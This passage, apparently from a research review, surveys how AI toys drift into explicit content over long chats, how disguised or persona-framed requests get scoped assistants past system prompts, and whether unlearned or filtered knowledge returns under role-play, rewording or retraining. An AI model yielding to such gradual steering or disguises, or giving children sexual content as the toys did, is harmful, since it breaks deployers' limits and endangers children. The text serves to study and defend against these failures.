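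When the researchers asked about sex or drugs early in a conversation, Kumma usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex explicitly and introduced topics that the researchers hadn't raised. Another toy, Miko 3, usually didn't remember earlier messages. That probably made it a duller companion, but it also made it harder to lead gradually away from its role.

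OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy took its bear, Kumma, off sale and brought it back a week later, as Santa Clara University's *Bunnies That Switch Voices, Sunflowers That Claim to Be Cacti* recounts. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys the following year. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. But a talking rabbit from Alilo gave explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had said it was reviewing the problem. The safety filters of the rabbit and a toy panda became less reliable as conversations went on. FoloToy could have improved Kumma with a better prompt, a filter or a different model, so the improvement isn't evidence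 for any one of them.

The problem affects more than a few badly made toys. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" in January. More than a quarter of the toys' responses in that assessment were unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). By 3 December 2026, Amazon had removed chatbot toys from at least eight brands (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The problem may be this broad partly because such toys take little work to build. PIRG's testers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three developer platforms in under 15 minutes each, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

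In PIRG's 2025 tests, the testers led Kumma step by step instead of using persona prompts, and they had no narrowed model to compare it with. Experiments on single-purpose assistants better show how well a system prompt keeps a model to its assigned task.

### Single-purpose assistants behind a system prompt

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, September 2025) used system prompts to turn each of about 26 general models into 21 assistants, including ones for banking, human resources and scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply to out-of-scope requests, and some examples.

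Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 outside it. The out-of-scope questions came from MMLU, the exam also used to test expert personas. The researchers first asked these questions directly. Then they had Llama-3.3 70B reword each one to look like a request within the assistant's scope, without changing the underlying question. For example, a banking assistant might receive a chemistry question worded as a banking one.

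The score combines the two things a deployer wants. Let $A$ be the percentage of in-scope requests that the model accepts, and let $R$ be the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope requests. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

This stays low if either number is low. A model that accepts everything has $A=100$ and $R=0$, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-scope requests, and it refused 98.38% of plain out-of-scope requests and 63.35% of disguised ones. Its average refusal rate was therefore 80.87%, and its score was

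$$\frac{2\times 99.05\times 80.87}{99.05+80.87}\approx 89.0$$

Despite its score of 89, GPT-5 failed to refuse more than a third of the disguised requests. The separate rates are more useful than the score for judging how a model might respond to a persona prompt, since a persona is also a way of presenting a request. The table gives some of the English-language results.

| Model | Accepts in-scope requests | Refuses plain out-of-scope requests | Refuses disguised ones | Score |
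|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 81.6% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 17 |

These results are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the leading models. They show that by late 2025 a system prompt could keep the best general models within their assigned scope quite well, though it hardly restrained some small open models. But Lei and colleagues got both Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which were among the best, to answer an out-of-scope coding question by disguising it further.

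Larger models did not always score higher. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 scored slightly higher than the 235-billion one. Versions that reason at length before answering did worse on average, and Lei and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model more room to justify accepting a request. But these reasoning versions varied widely, with the 30-billion one refusing 93% of disguised requests and the 32-billion one only 4%.

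The disguise also made answers less accurate. Llama-3.3 70B got 83.5% of the original exam questions right, but only 71.3% of the versions rewritten for the bank helper. So the rewriting made the model much more likely to comply but somewhat less likely to answer correctly. A persona prompt usually leaves the request unchanged, so it may not cause the same loss of accuracy.

Models were more likely to answer an out-of-scope request after they had already answered one. In a test of the human-resources helper, the researchers gave each model a disguised request that it had previously accepted, followed by a new one. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain requests and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. Gemma-3 27B still refused 99% of plain requests, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74% to 23%. Wolf and colleagues' mixture account would predict something like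 this, because the model's own out-of-role answer becomes evidence for the other role. A persona prompt that elicits one answer may therefore elicit more, at least for a while, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that personas fade over long conversations.

### How much depends on the wording of the prompt

System prompts vary widely in how much protection they provide. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. With only the first paragraph, Mistral 24B refused 7% of disguised requests. With all eight, it refused 77%, but its acceptance of in-scope requests fell from 91% to 72%. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for plain requests rose from 18% to 71%, but it never refused more than 5% of disguised ones.

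For Llama, a reminder after the user's message to return to the system prompt before answering worked much better. Llama's refusal rate for disguised requests rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of in-scope requests. It could evidently already distinguish the two kinds of request. Its earlier failures came from giving too much weight to the user's latest message, which is also where a user would put a persona prompt. But the same reminder reduced Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of in-scope requests from 74% to 37%, and GPT-5's score rose by only 3 points.

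Comparisons between prompting and training can be hard to interpret, because an experiment that compares a carefully trained model with one given a one-line instruction may mostly measure how poor the instruction was.

### Prompting and training on the same model

In 2024, Yunis and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same models. The trained versions also kept the short system prompt, so the experiment measured what training added to the prompt.

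Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary refusal training described earlier, shows the model one correct output for each prompt, while preference training shows it a better and a worse one. Yunis and colleagues used a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation, in which the better output was the proper answer for in-scope prompts and the refusal for out-of-scope ones.

The probe is a filter that accepts or rejects each request based on the frozen model's internal activity, averaged over the whole prompt at each layer.

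Circuit breakers act on the model's internal representations of the prompt. Let $r$ be a representation before training and $r'$ the same one afterwards. Training penalises

$$\|r'-r\|^2 \;\text{ for in-scope prompts},\qquad \max\{0,\cos(r,r')\}\;\text{ for out-of-scope prompts}$$

The squared distance keeps in-scope representations where they were, so the model still does its job as before. The cosine is 1 when $r$ and $r'$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If $r$ is $(3,4)$, leaving it unchanged gives a loss of 1, and moving it to $(4,-3)$ gives a loss of 0. The later layers then receive a representation they can't use, and the answer often breaks down into one repeated fragment. Yunis and colleagues counted this as a refusal. It would baffle a customer, but it is no more useful to an attacker than a polite refusal.

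The hardest test used kinds of request that were absent from training. In one version, Mistral-7B-Instruct had six classification and writing tasks in scope, such as judging sentiment and summarising, and was trained to refuse mathematics and programming requests. It was then tested on question answering and general requests, such as one for a recipe. Another version reversed the roles, with mathematics and programming in scope.

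| Method | In-scope requests wrongly refused (text tasks in scope) | Unseen kinds refused (text tasks in scope) | Unseen kinds refused (mathematics and programming in scope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 96% |
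| Probe | 19% | 91% | 93% |

Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of requests of the kinds it was trained on, so these methods differ almost entirely in how often they refuse new kinds. Refusal rates for new kinds vary widely (79% ± 23 for circuit breakers), so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The probe had a high refusal rate, but it also refused nearly a fifth of legitimate requests. Fine-tuning was weaker at refusing but improved the model's performance on its own tasks, raising its score on a rough 0-to-1 measure of answer quality from 0.25 to 0.46. Circuit breakers left the score at 0.25. A deployer who looked only at how well the assistant did its job would choose fine-tuning and, with the text tasks in scope, would get a model that answered out-of-scope requests more often than it did before fine-tuning.

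### Why fine-tuning can do worse than the prompt

The likely reason is that the training examples fit more than one rule. A model that sees refusals only for mathematics and programming could learn to refuse everything outside its six tasks, or to refuse only mathematics and programming. Under the narrower rule, it would answer a request for a recipe, which resembles the writing tasks it has just learned to answer. The system prompt states the broader rule, but training does little to make the model rely on the prompt if the narrower rule fits the examples equally well.

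Further experiments fit this explanation. Yunis and colleagues kept the number of refusal examples at 2,048 but drew them from increasingly varied tasks. Circuit breakers did relatively well when the examples covered few kinds of task, but fine-tuning improved greatly as variety grew and eventually gave the best results. In other tests, most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, so variety seems to matter more than quantity. Circuit breakers could get worse with more varied data, perhaps because it is hard to turn many different representations away from their old directions at once. They were also hard to tune, and small changes in training length could alter the results drastically.

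Fine-tuning worked even worse for Lei and colleagues. They trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants, and half of the examples paired an out-of-scope request with a fixed refusal. Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate for plain out-of-scope requests fell from 60% to 3%, and its score fell from 51 to 9. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 54% for plain requests but rose from 18% to 35% for disguised ones, and its score fell from 64 to 58.

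This result is weaker evidence against narrowing than it first appears. The training was meant to teach the models to tell in-scope from out-of-scope requests for any assistant, and it didn't confine them to one job. The in-scope answers in the training data also came from the models running without a system prompt, which may have taught them to ignore system prompts. Still, a deployer can't assume that training a model on refusals will make it refuse more often.

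Training examples that leave out personas could create a serious gap. Suppose a bank trains its assistant to refuse requests for poems, code and recipes, but none of those requests assigns it a role. The assistant may not learn to refuse when a user tells it to play a chef and then asks for a recipe. The bank could add out-of-scope requests that use many different roles. It would also need in-scope requests with roles, or the assistant might learn to refuse a question about fees because the customer asked it to answer as a pirate. Neither study tried training on such a mix.

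### Internal changes and resistance to attack

Fine-tuning and preference training change a model's internal representations only near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers change them throughout. Yunis and colleagues suggest that changing representations only near the end leaves "cracks" for an attacker to exploit, and that changes throughout the prompt are harder to get around.

They then attacked the scoped versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct in seven ways, editing the user's message but not the system prompt. The system prompt alone and ordinary fine-tuning both did poorly, and preference training often failed. Circuit breakers did better, with or without fine-tuning first. The probe was also strong, though it again refused too many legitimate requests. No method came close to perfect. The strongest attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrote the request, needed so much computation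 that they used only ten prompts for each kind of task, so its results are rough.

The "cracks" explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the probe resisted most of the attacks without changing any of the model's representations. But the probe reads the whole prompt, so resistance may depend on basing the decision to refuse on all of the text rather than just the last part. Circuit breakers also changed the representations much less on unseen kinds of request, which may be why their refusals were less reliable there.

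One of the seven attacks comes close to a persona prompt. It gave the model a new job description in the user's message, in the same form as the deployer's. The new role is a mild persona, another ordinary assistant with no bad character, but it conflicts with the deployer's role as a persona prompt would.

Another attack kept the models from refusing, whichever method was used, but their outputs were mostly generic phrases or unreadable text rather than real answers.

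### From straying to harm

Both studies measured whether a model strayed from its task, which is usually harmless. A bank helper that answers an astronomy question wastes some of the bank's money and may embarrass it. Lei and colleagues argue that when a model answers forbidden but harmless questions, this loss of control is a sign of weaker safeguards generally. That is possible, but the two kinds of refusal have different origins. Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests but reward them for answering astronomy questions. A model could therefore answer astronomy questions it was told to refuse and still refuse to help with nerve agents.

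Refusing out-of-scope requests can nevertheless give a deployer a second safeguard. If a user casts a bank's assistant as a rogue chemist and asks for a toxin, the assistant can refuse because the request is dangerous or because it isn't about banking. For a rough estimate of the added protection, suppose that a persona gets a general model with no set scope to comply with 60% of harmful requests, an invented figure, and that refusal on grounds of scope works independently, at the rates in Yunis and colleagues' test with text tasks in scope. The model would then give harmful answers to about 35% of requests with the system prompt, which stops 42%, and about 13% with circuit breakers, which stop 79%.

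The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a persona that gets a model to ignore its safety training may also get it to ignore the limits on its scope. If the persona halved the circuit breakers' refusal rate, harmful answers would rise from 13% to 36%, about the same as with the system prompt if the persona didn't weaken it. The persona might weaken the prompt even more.

Refusing out-of-scope requests, however reliably, would not prevent harm within the model's scope. A bank's assistant playing a bully can insult a customer while correctly explaining an overdraft fee, which is a request it should accept. A toy has a wider scope, since its job includes almost any subject a child brings up, and whether an answer is acceptable depends on how the toy treats the subject. Its maker would find it hard to list out-of-scope topics, and harder still to collect examples of every unsuitable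 way to discuss the permitted ones.

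## Whether unlearned knowledge returns when the model plays a role

An assistant that refuses out-of-scope requests may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge but may only suppress it, in which case prompting the model to play a role might bring it back.

At least two studies have directly tested unlearned models with role-play prompts. Both used harmless facts about real or invented people, so any conclusion about dangerous knowledge is an inference.

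### Two methods of unlearning

Most unlearning methods start with a trained model, a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to keep. The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so each step makes the unwanted answers less likely. It has no natural stopping point, and running it for too long ruins the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also penalises the unwanted answers, but it eases off as they become rare. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a loss that simplifies to

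$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how fast the pressure fades. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when $r=1$. It is 0.19 once the answer is ten times rarer and 0.02 once it is a hundred times rarer. At the start, NPO pushes the answer's log probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. At $r=0.1$ it pushes with 18% of that force, and at $r=0.01$ with 2%. Developers usually add a second term that preserves the model's behaviour on the retain set. The loss measures only how likely the answer is, so it can be low while the knowledge behind the answer is still in the weights.

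Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity instead. Before training, the developer picks a random direction $u$ and a scale $c$. For every token in the forget set, training then penalises

$$\|h-c\,u\|^2$$

where $h$ is the token's representation at a chosen layer. Suppose representations had two dimensions, $u$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $c$ were 10. The target would be $(6,8)$. Two tokens from a virology text, at $(3,1)$ and $(-2,5)$, would have losses of 58 and 73, and training would move both towards the target. As they converge on the same arbitrary point, later layers lose the information that told them apart. A second term keeps the representations of harmless text where they were.

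Unlearning can damage more than the knowledge it targets. In a question about when somebody died, only a few words concern the fact itself, but unlearning can also penalize common words such as "when" and "did". *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the general collapse of heavily unlearned models to penalizing these common words.

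### Role-play prompts about invented authors

The most direct evidence comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), which used a standard set of 20 questions on each of 200 fictional authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the researchers' own training. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B on all 4,000 questions and answers, then made it unlearn the 40 about two of the authors. They did this separately with NPO, RMU and two variants of NPO. SimNPO drops NPO's frozen copy of the model, and AltPO also rewards a plausible alternative answer.

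The unlearning seemed to work on ordinary questions. A measure called forget quality compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model trained only on the other authors, and the best score is 1. NPO and AltPO scored 0.92, SimNPO almost exactly 1, and RMU 0.77.

The team then tried eight types of prompt, including role-play. Another model wrote the prompts and reworded those that failed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

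| Type of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Direct question | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Average of all eight types | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The original model, without unlearning, leaked in 87.5% of cases on average. By this measure, the unlearned models had forgotten remarkably little.

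The role seems to have made almost no difference. Out of 40 questions, role-play drew one fewer leak than direct questions from each of the NPO and AltPO models, the same number from SimNPO, and two more from RMU. Averaged over the four models, the leak rate was 80% for both types of prompt. If these rates are right, the facts were about as easy to get without a role, and the weakness is in the unlearning.

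The comparison is rough. The direct questions also pressed the model for a full answer and could be reworded several times, so they involved some persuasion too. With a sample of 40, chance could hide a ten-point difference for any one model. The study's only published role-play example cast the model as a different kind of AI assistant, not as a character such as a chemist. Because Gupta and colleagues give only an overall average for the original model, readers can't tell whether unlearning changed the persona effect.

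All four methods targeted facts rather than the role. Li and colleagues' method, PACE, targets a tendency. In *From Facts to Personas*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove a chosen role's style and knowledge together.

### Whether the leaks were real

The 80% leak rate depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. One of the researchers checked ten answers, chosen to cover every method and type of prompt, without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher and the judge agreed on seven. In one of the other three, the judge gave a real leak a score of 0.19, just below the threshold. In the remaining two, it counted wrong answers as leaks. In one of these, a model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored the answer 0.74, although the parents in the invented biography were a florist and a game developer. Raising the threshold a little would not have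 corrected that error.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with a measure of word overlap between each answer and the correct one, and found a correlation of 0.92 over all 1,280 answers. This is only limited support for the judge's accuracy, because the wrong answer about the parents shares most of its words with the right one.

Some of the facts are also easy to guess. The role-play answer in the audit correctly gave an author's gender. The paper's main example of a recovered fact is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and a model that had never read about him might well give the same answer. Other leaks can't be luck, because one model named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had supposedly won, and another reproduced a long sentence about a second author's parents word for word.

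Gupta and colleagues report no leak rate for a model that had never learned the facts, scored by the same judge. The study needed this control to show how much of the leak rate comes from guesses and the judge's mistakes. If the control's rate were 60%, unlearning that lowered the leak rate from 87.5% to 75% would have removed 12.5 of a possible 27.5 points, or nearly half. If the control's rate were 5%, the same drop would be only 15% of what was possible.

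Two other studies help a little in interpreting Gupta's rates. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) found that ten models never trained on the invented authors answered 0% of questions about them correctly. They scored answers differently, however, so we can't tell how often such a model's answers would count as leaks under Gupta's judge. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) asked plain questions of a smaller model unlearned with the same four methods. They found leak rates between 0.25% and 4.75%, counting only answers that gave essentially the whole fact. Their models had also unlearned 20 authors, not two. Even allowing for these differences, the wide gap between their rates and Gupta's suggests that the low threshold and repeated rewording raised Gupta's rates considerably.

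The result for RMU looks especially fragile. RMU leaked the most in Gupta's tests and the least on Rybak's plain questions. The judge scored the three RMU answers in the audit 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214, all close to the threshold. Two of them wrongly described an invented literary author as a writer of programming manuals. A slightly different threshold might have changed RMU's rates considerably.

A test that doesn't depend on the wording of answers would avoid some of these problems. Peleg and colleagues compare a model's internal activity on a question that names a subject with its activity on the same question without the name. The differences tend to point the same way when the model knows the subject and scatter when it doesn't. This measure cleanly separated Harry Potter from the invented authors in all ten models. After unlearning, more scattered differences were associated with less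 recovery of the knowledge when the prompt contained worked examples, with a correlation of about −0.5. For other kinds of attack, the correlation varied and sometimes changed sign. The attacks didn't include role-play, so developers can't yet use this measure to predict how an unlearned model will respond to a persona.

### Famous people

Facts a model learned from thousands of ordinary documents may be harder to remove than facts from one recent round of training. *RWKU* (2024) therefore targets knowledge about 200 famous people. In the main experiment, Jin, Cao and colleagues removed knowledge about one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. They assumed that a developer wouldn't have the original training text, so they had the model itself write the descriptions for the forget set.

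Each model received sentences to complete, ordinary questions and nine types of adversarial probe. In one type, the model had to answer as an expert, historian or scientist. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure roughly how much of the correct answer's wording the model produced. The table gives results for LLaMA3-8B. Neighbouring facts are facts the model should have kept, about people and things related to what it was meant to forget.

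| Method | Sentences to complete | Questions | Adversarial probes | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction only | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

NPO did much better here than in Gupta's tests. It reduced the score on adversarial probes from 77.7 to 24.8, only 3.8 points above the score on ordinary questions. After gradient ascent, the difference was 15.1 points. Adversarial prompts can therefore undo some unlearning methods much more than others.

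Jin and colleagues show the results for role-play only in a chart, without exact figures. In the text, they name four types of probe as effective at drawing out unlearned knowledge, and role-play isn't among them. This agrees with the comparison in Gupta's study, but the two studies differ on multiple choice, which was one of the effective types for Jin and colleagues and the least effective for Gupta and colleagues.

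A single kind of test can be misleading. Training the model to say "I don't know" was among the best unlearning methods when the test used questions, but when the model had to complete a sentence, it produced nearly as much of the knowledge as before. The training had taught it to decline questions and had left most of the knowledge in place.

The models in the last row revealed less than any of the unlearned models, even though their weights were unchanged and they were only told to act as if they had forgotten the person. This weakens the case for narrowing. The comparison is close to one of Casper's tests, which is whether a scoped model is safer than one told to act as if it were scoped. The unlearning methods failed that test on LLaMA3.

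The instruction had weaknesses too. It suppressed more of the neighbouring facts than any other method in the table, and adversarial probes raised its score from 1.9 to 10.3, more than they raised NPO's. On Phi-3, a smaller model, it lowered the score for ordinary questions only from 47.4 to 34.6, compared with 16.9 for NPO. Gupta and colleagues also found prompt-based methods unreliable. When they raised the number of forgotten authors from two to 20, the forget quality of two such methods fell below 0.01, while NPO and related methods stayed above 0.9.

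Unlearning in general gets harder as the number of things to remove grows. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about several people at once, gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30 people, and NPO couldn't remove that knowledge while preserving the rest of what the model knew. Narrowing a bank's assistant to banking would mean removing whole subjects.

### Recovery by retraining

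A stricter test of whether knowledge is gone is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge comes back, an effect called relearning. Retraining on the forgotten facts themselves would prove little, because the model could just be learning them from scratch.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a design that avoids this problem. The tester divides the facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group reveals almost nothing about the other. The model unlearns both groups. The tester then retrains it on the first group and asks about the second. If the second group returns, it must still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't teach it. Xiao and colleagues report that the leading methods of the time allowed more than 88% of the knowledge to come back.

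Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. A model's internal activity varies mostly along a few directions that many texts share, which they call dominant components, and only slightly along many others. Standard unlearning mainly changes the dominant ones. When a model retrains on some of the forgotten facts, it quickly restores these shared directions, and that helps it to recall the other facts too. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining undoes along one direction is about

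$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activity along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma^2T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change along it, but only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant components from the calculation before applying the penalty, so that training has to change the less variable directions. They combined it with two earlier techniques. One pushes the outputs of certain layers to be perpendicular to their old values, much as circuit breakers do, and the other, called CIR, removes the dominant components from each training update. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where random guessing would score about 25%.

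| Method | General knowledge exam | Cyberattack questions after unlearning | Same questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 57.6% | not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Earlier techniques combined | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With minor component unlearning added | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After retraining, the RMU model regained about 90% of the accuracy it had lost. The model unlearned with the best combination of techniques regained about 18%, and only 9% on questions about biological weapons. That combination hardly affected general knowledge, whereas RMU lowered the model's score on the general exam by 12 points. Much of the improvement came from the earlier techniques, and adding minor component unlearning to RMU alone made little difference. Still, the results are evidence against the view that unlearning can only suppress knowledge.

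### What a user can do by typing

Retraining requires the model's weights or at least access to a fine-tuning service, and a customer using a bank's chatbot has neither. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sorts attackers by their access, from people who can only send prompts to people with full control of the weights. It concludes that suppression stops casual extraction by prompts but not a determined, systematic search. It sets true forgetting as the minimum for hazardous knowledge and finds that no method it reviewed achieves this. That standard makes sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it is stricter than a deployer needs against someone who types a persona prompt into a chat window.

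A deployer can also cause relearning by accident. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning. A company that buys an unlearned model and trains it on customer conversations may restore some of what the developer removed, so it should repeat the recovery tests afterward.

Rewording a prompt can recover much of a model's unlearned knowledge without retraining. Zhang and colleagues used no roles and reworded questions that six kinds of unlearned model had answered wrongly. On average, they recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about recent news, 31% of those about the Harry Potter books and 54% of those about biological hazards. An ordinary user would recover fewer, because the team used measurements on the original model to choose its wording and tried several versions of each question. The questions about biological hazards were also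 multiple choice, so repeated attempts would sometimes succeed by luck. RMU resisted rewording well on the open-ended questions, with 10% of answers recovered for news and 14% for the books, which is another reason to doubt its poor result in Gupta's study.

Automated searches through thousands of prompts recover more unlearned knowledge than plain questions do. Rybak and colleagues found that how well an unlearning method resists retraining is a poor predictor of how well it resists these searches. The methods that best withstood retraining in Xiao and colleagues' tests may therefore do less well against prompts, which Xiao and colleagues didn't test.

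### Whether partial removal is worth having

Siddiqui and colleagues argued that removal is worthwhile even if it only makes knowledge harder to extract. The benefit depends on how much harder extraction becomes. In the invented toxin example earlier, narrowing made harmful answers 25 times rarer. Measured reductions under adversarial prompts are much smaller. In Gupta's study, the average leak rate fell by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. In the RWKU tests, NPO reduced the score by a factor of about three.

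Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, also achieved about a threefold reduction, using a different method. They look for a direction in the model's internal activity that marks a particular person and damp the activity along it. They then train a small addition to the weights to make the model behave the same way without the damping. On Llama-3.1-8B, adversarial prompts recovered information about the target people in 63.9% of cases before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. The prompts included long conversations and other languages, but apparently no role-play.

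Other methods in the same comparison increased recovery. After SimNPO, it was 74.6%, about 11 points higher than from the original model. The new method was also less convincing on a Llama model about the size of the one Gupta and colleagues used. That model never named the target person, but early in its answers it gave words associated with the person about three times as much probability as before. A deployer can't assume that an unlearned model is even slightly safer without testing it.

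For dangerous instructions, a modest reduction can have a larger effect than these rates suggest, because a procedure usually requires several correct facts. Suppose it requires five, the user has to get all of them from the model, and the model reveals each one independently at the rates above. Mahmood's method then cuts the chance of getting all five from about 11% to 0.03%, while NPO in Gupta's tests cuts it only from 51% to 20%. Real facts about one subject are unlikely to be independent, though, and a prompt that recovers one may recover the rest. The protection is also weaker against people who already know some of the facts. Even with Mahmood's method, someone who has three of the five would get the other two about 4% of the time.

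## Models that never learned the harmful material

Unlearning has to undo knowledge that training has already spread through a model's weights. A developer can avoid this by removing the harmful material from the training text, but then has to train a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that might help someone make a weapon. Stephen Casper co-led the work, and the experiments include several of his 2023 tests for scoped models.

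### Filtering out hazardous biology

The team used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on hazardous topics. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The strong filter removed the rest. A weaker filter also removed them for most of training, but in the final stage it passed them to a small classifier, which kept nearly half. In one test set, the term list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

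The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark, but many of its questions could be answered without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and for about a third of the questions, three other models all chose the right answer without seeing the question. The researchers removed those questions and added a second test, in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

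| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second test, the model trained with the strong filter scored at chance. On multiple choice, the filter removed only about 8 of the 18 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. The remaining points could come from real knowledge that got past the filter, or from skill at multiple-choice questions that the team's checks missed. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower scores.

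Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but had far more training, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model of modest ability, with almost no loss of its other abilities.

### Further training and supplied information

Filtering differs most clearly from unlearning when someone retrains the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on hazardous biology papers, and the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected after training could withstand. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. The team thinks an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training text, since the benchmark and its collections of papers had cost more than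 $200,000 to make.

The result for retraining on harmless text may matter more to an ordinary deployer. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the protection from circuit breakers, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. A company could probably fine-tune a filtered model on its customers' conversations without giving it that knowledge.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so they fail Casper's proposed test of giving a scoped model the relevant research papers. Circuit breakers made the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, and filtering and circuit breakers worked best together. But no combination withstood an attacker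 who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs might last longer than ignorance. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A model can learn from fragments of text. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that works on whole documents must either drop an entire article on greenhouse farming to remove one sentence about food poisoning or keep the sentence.

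In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. A small classifier marks the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject. They then either leave those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology.

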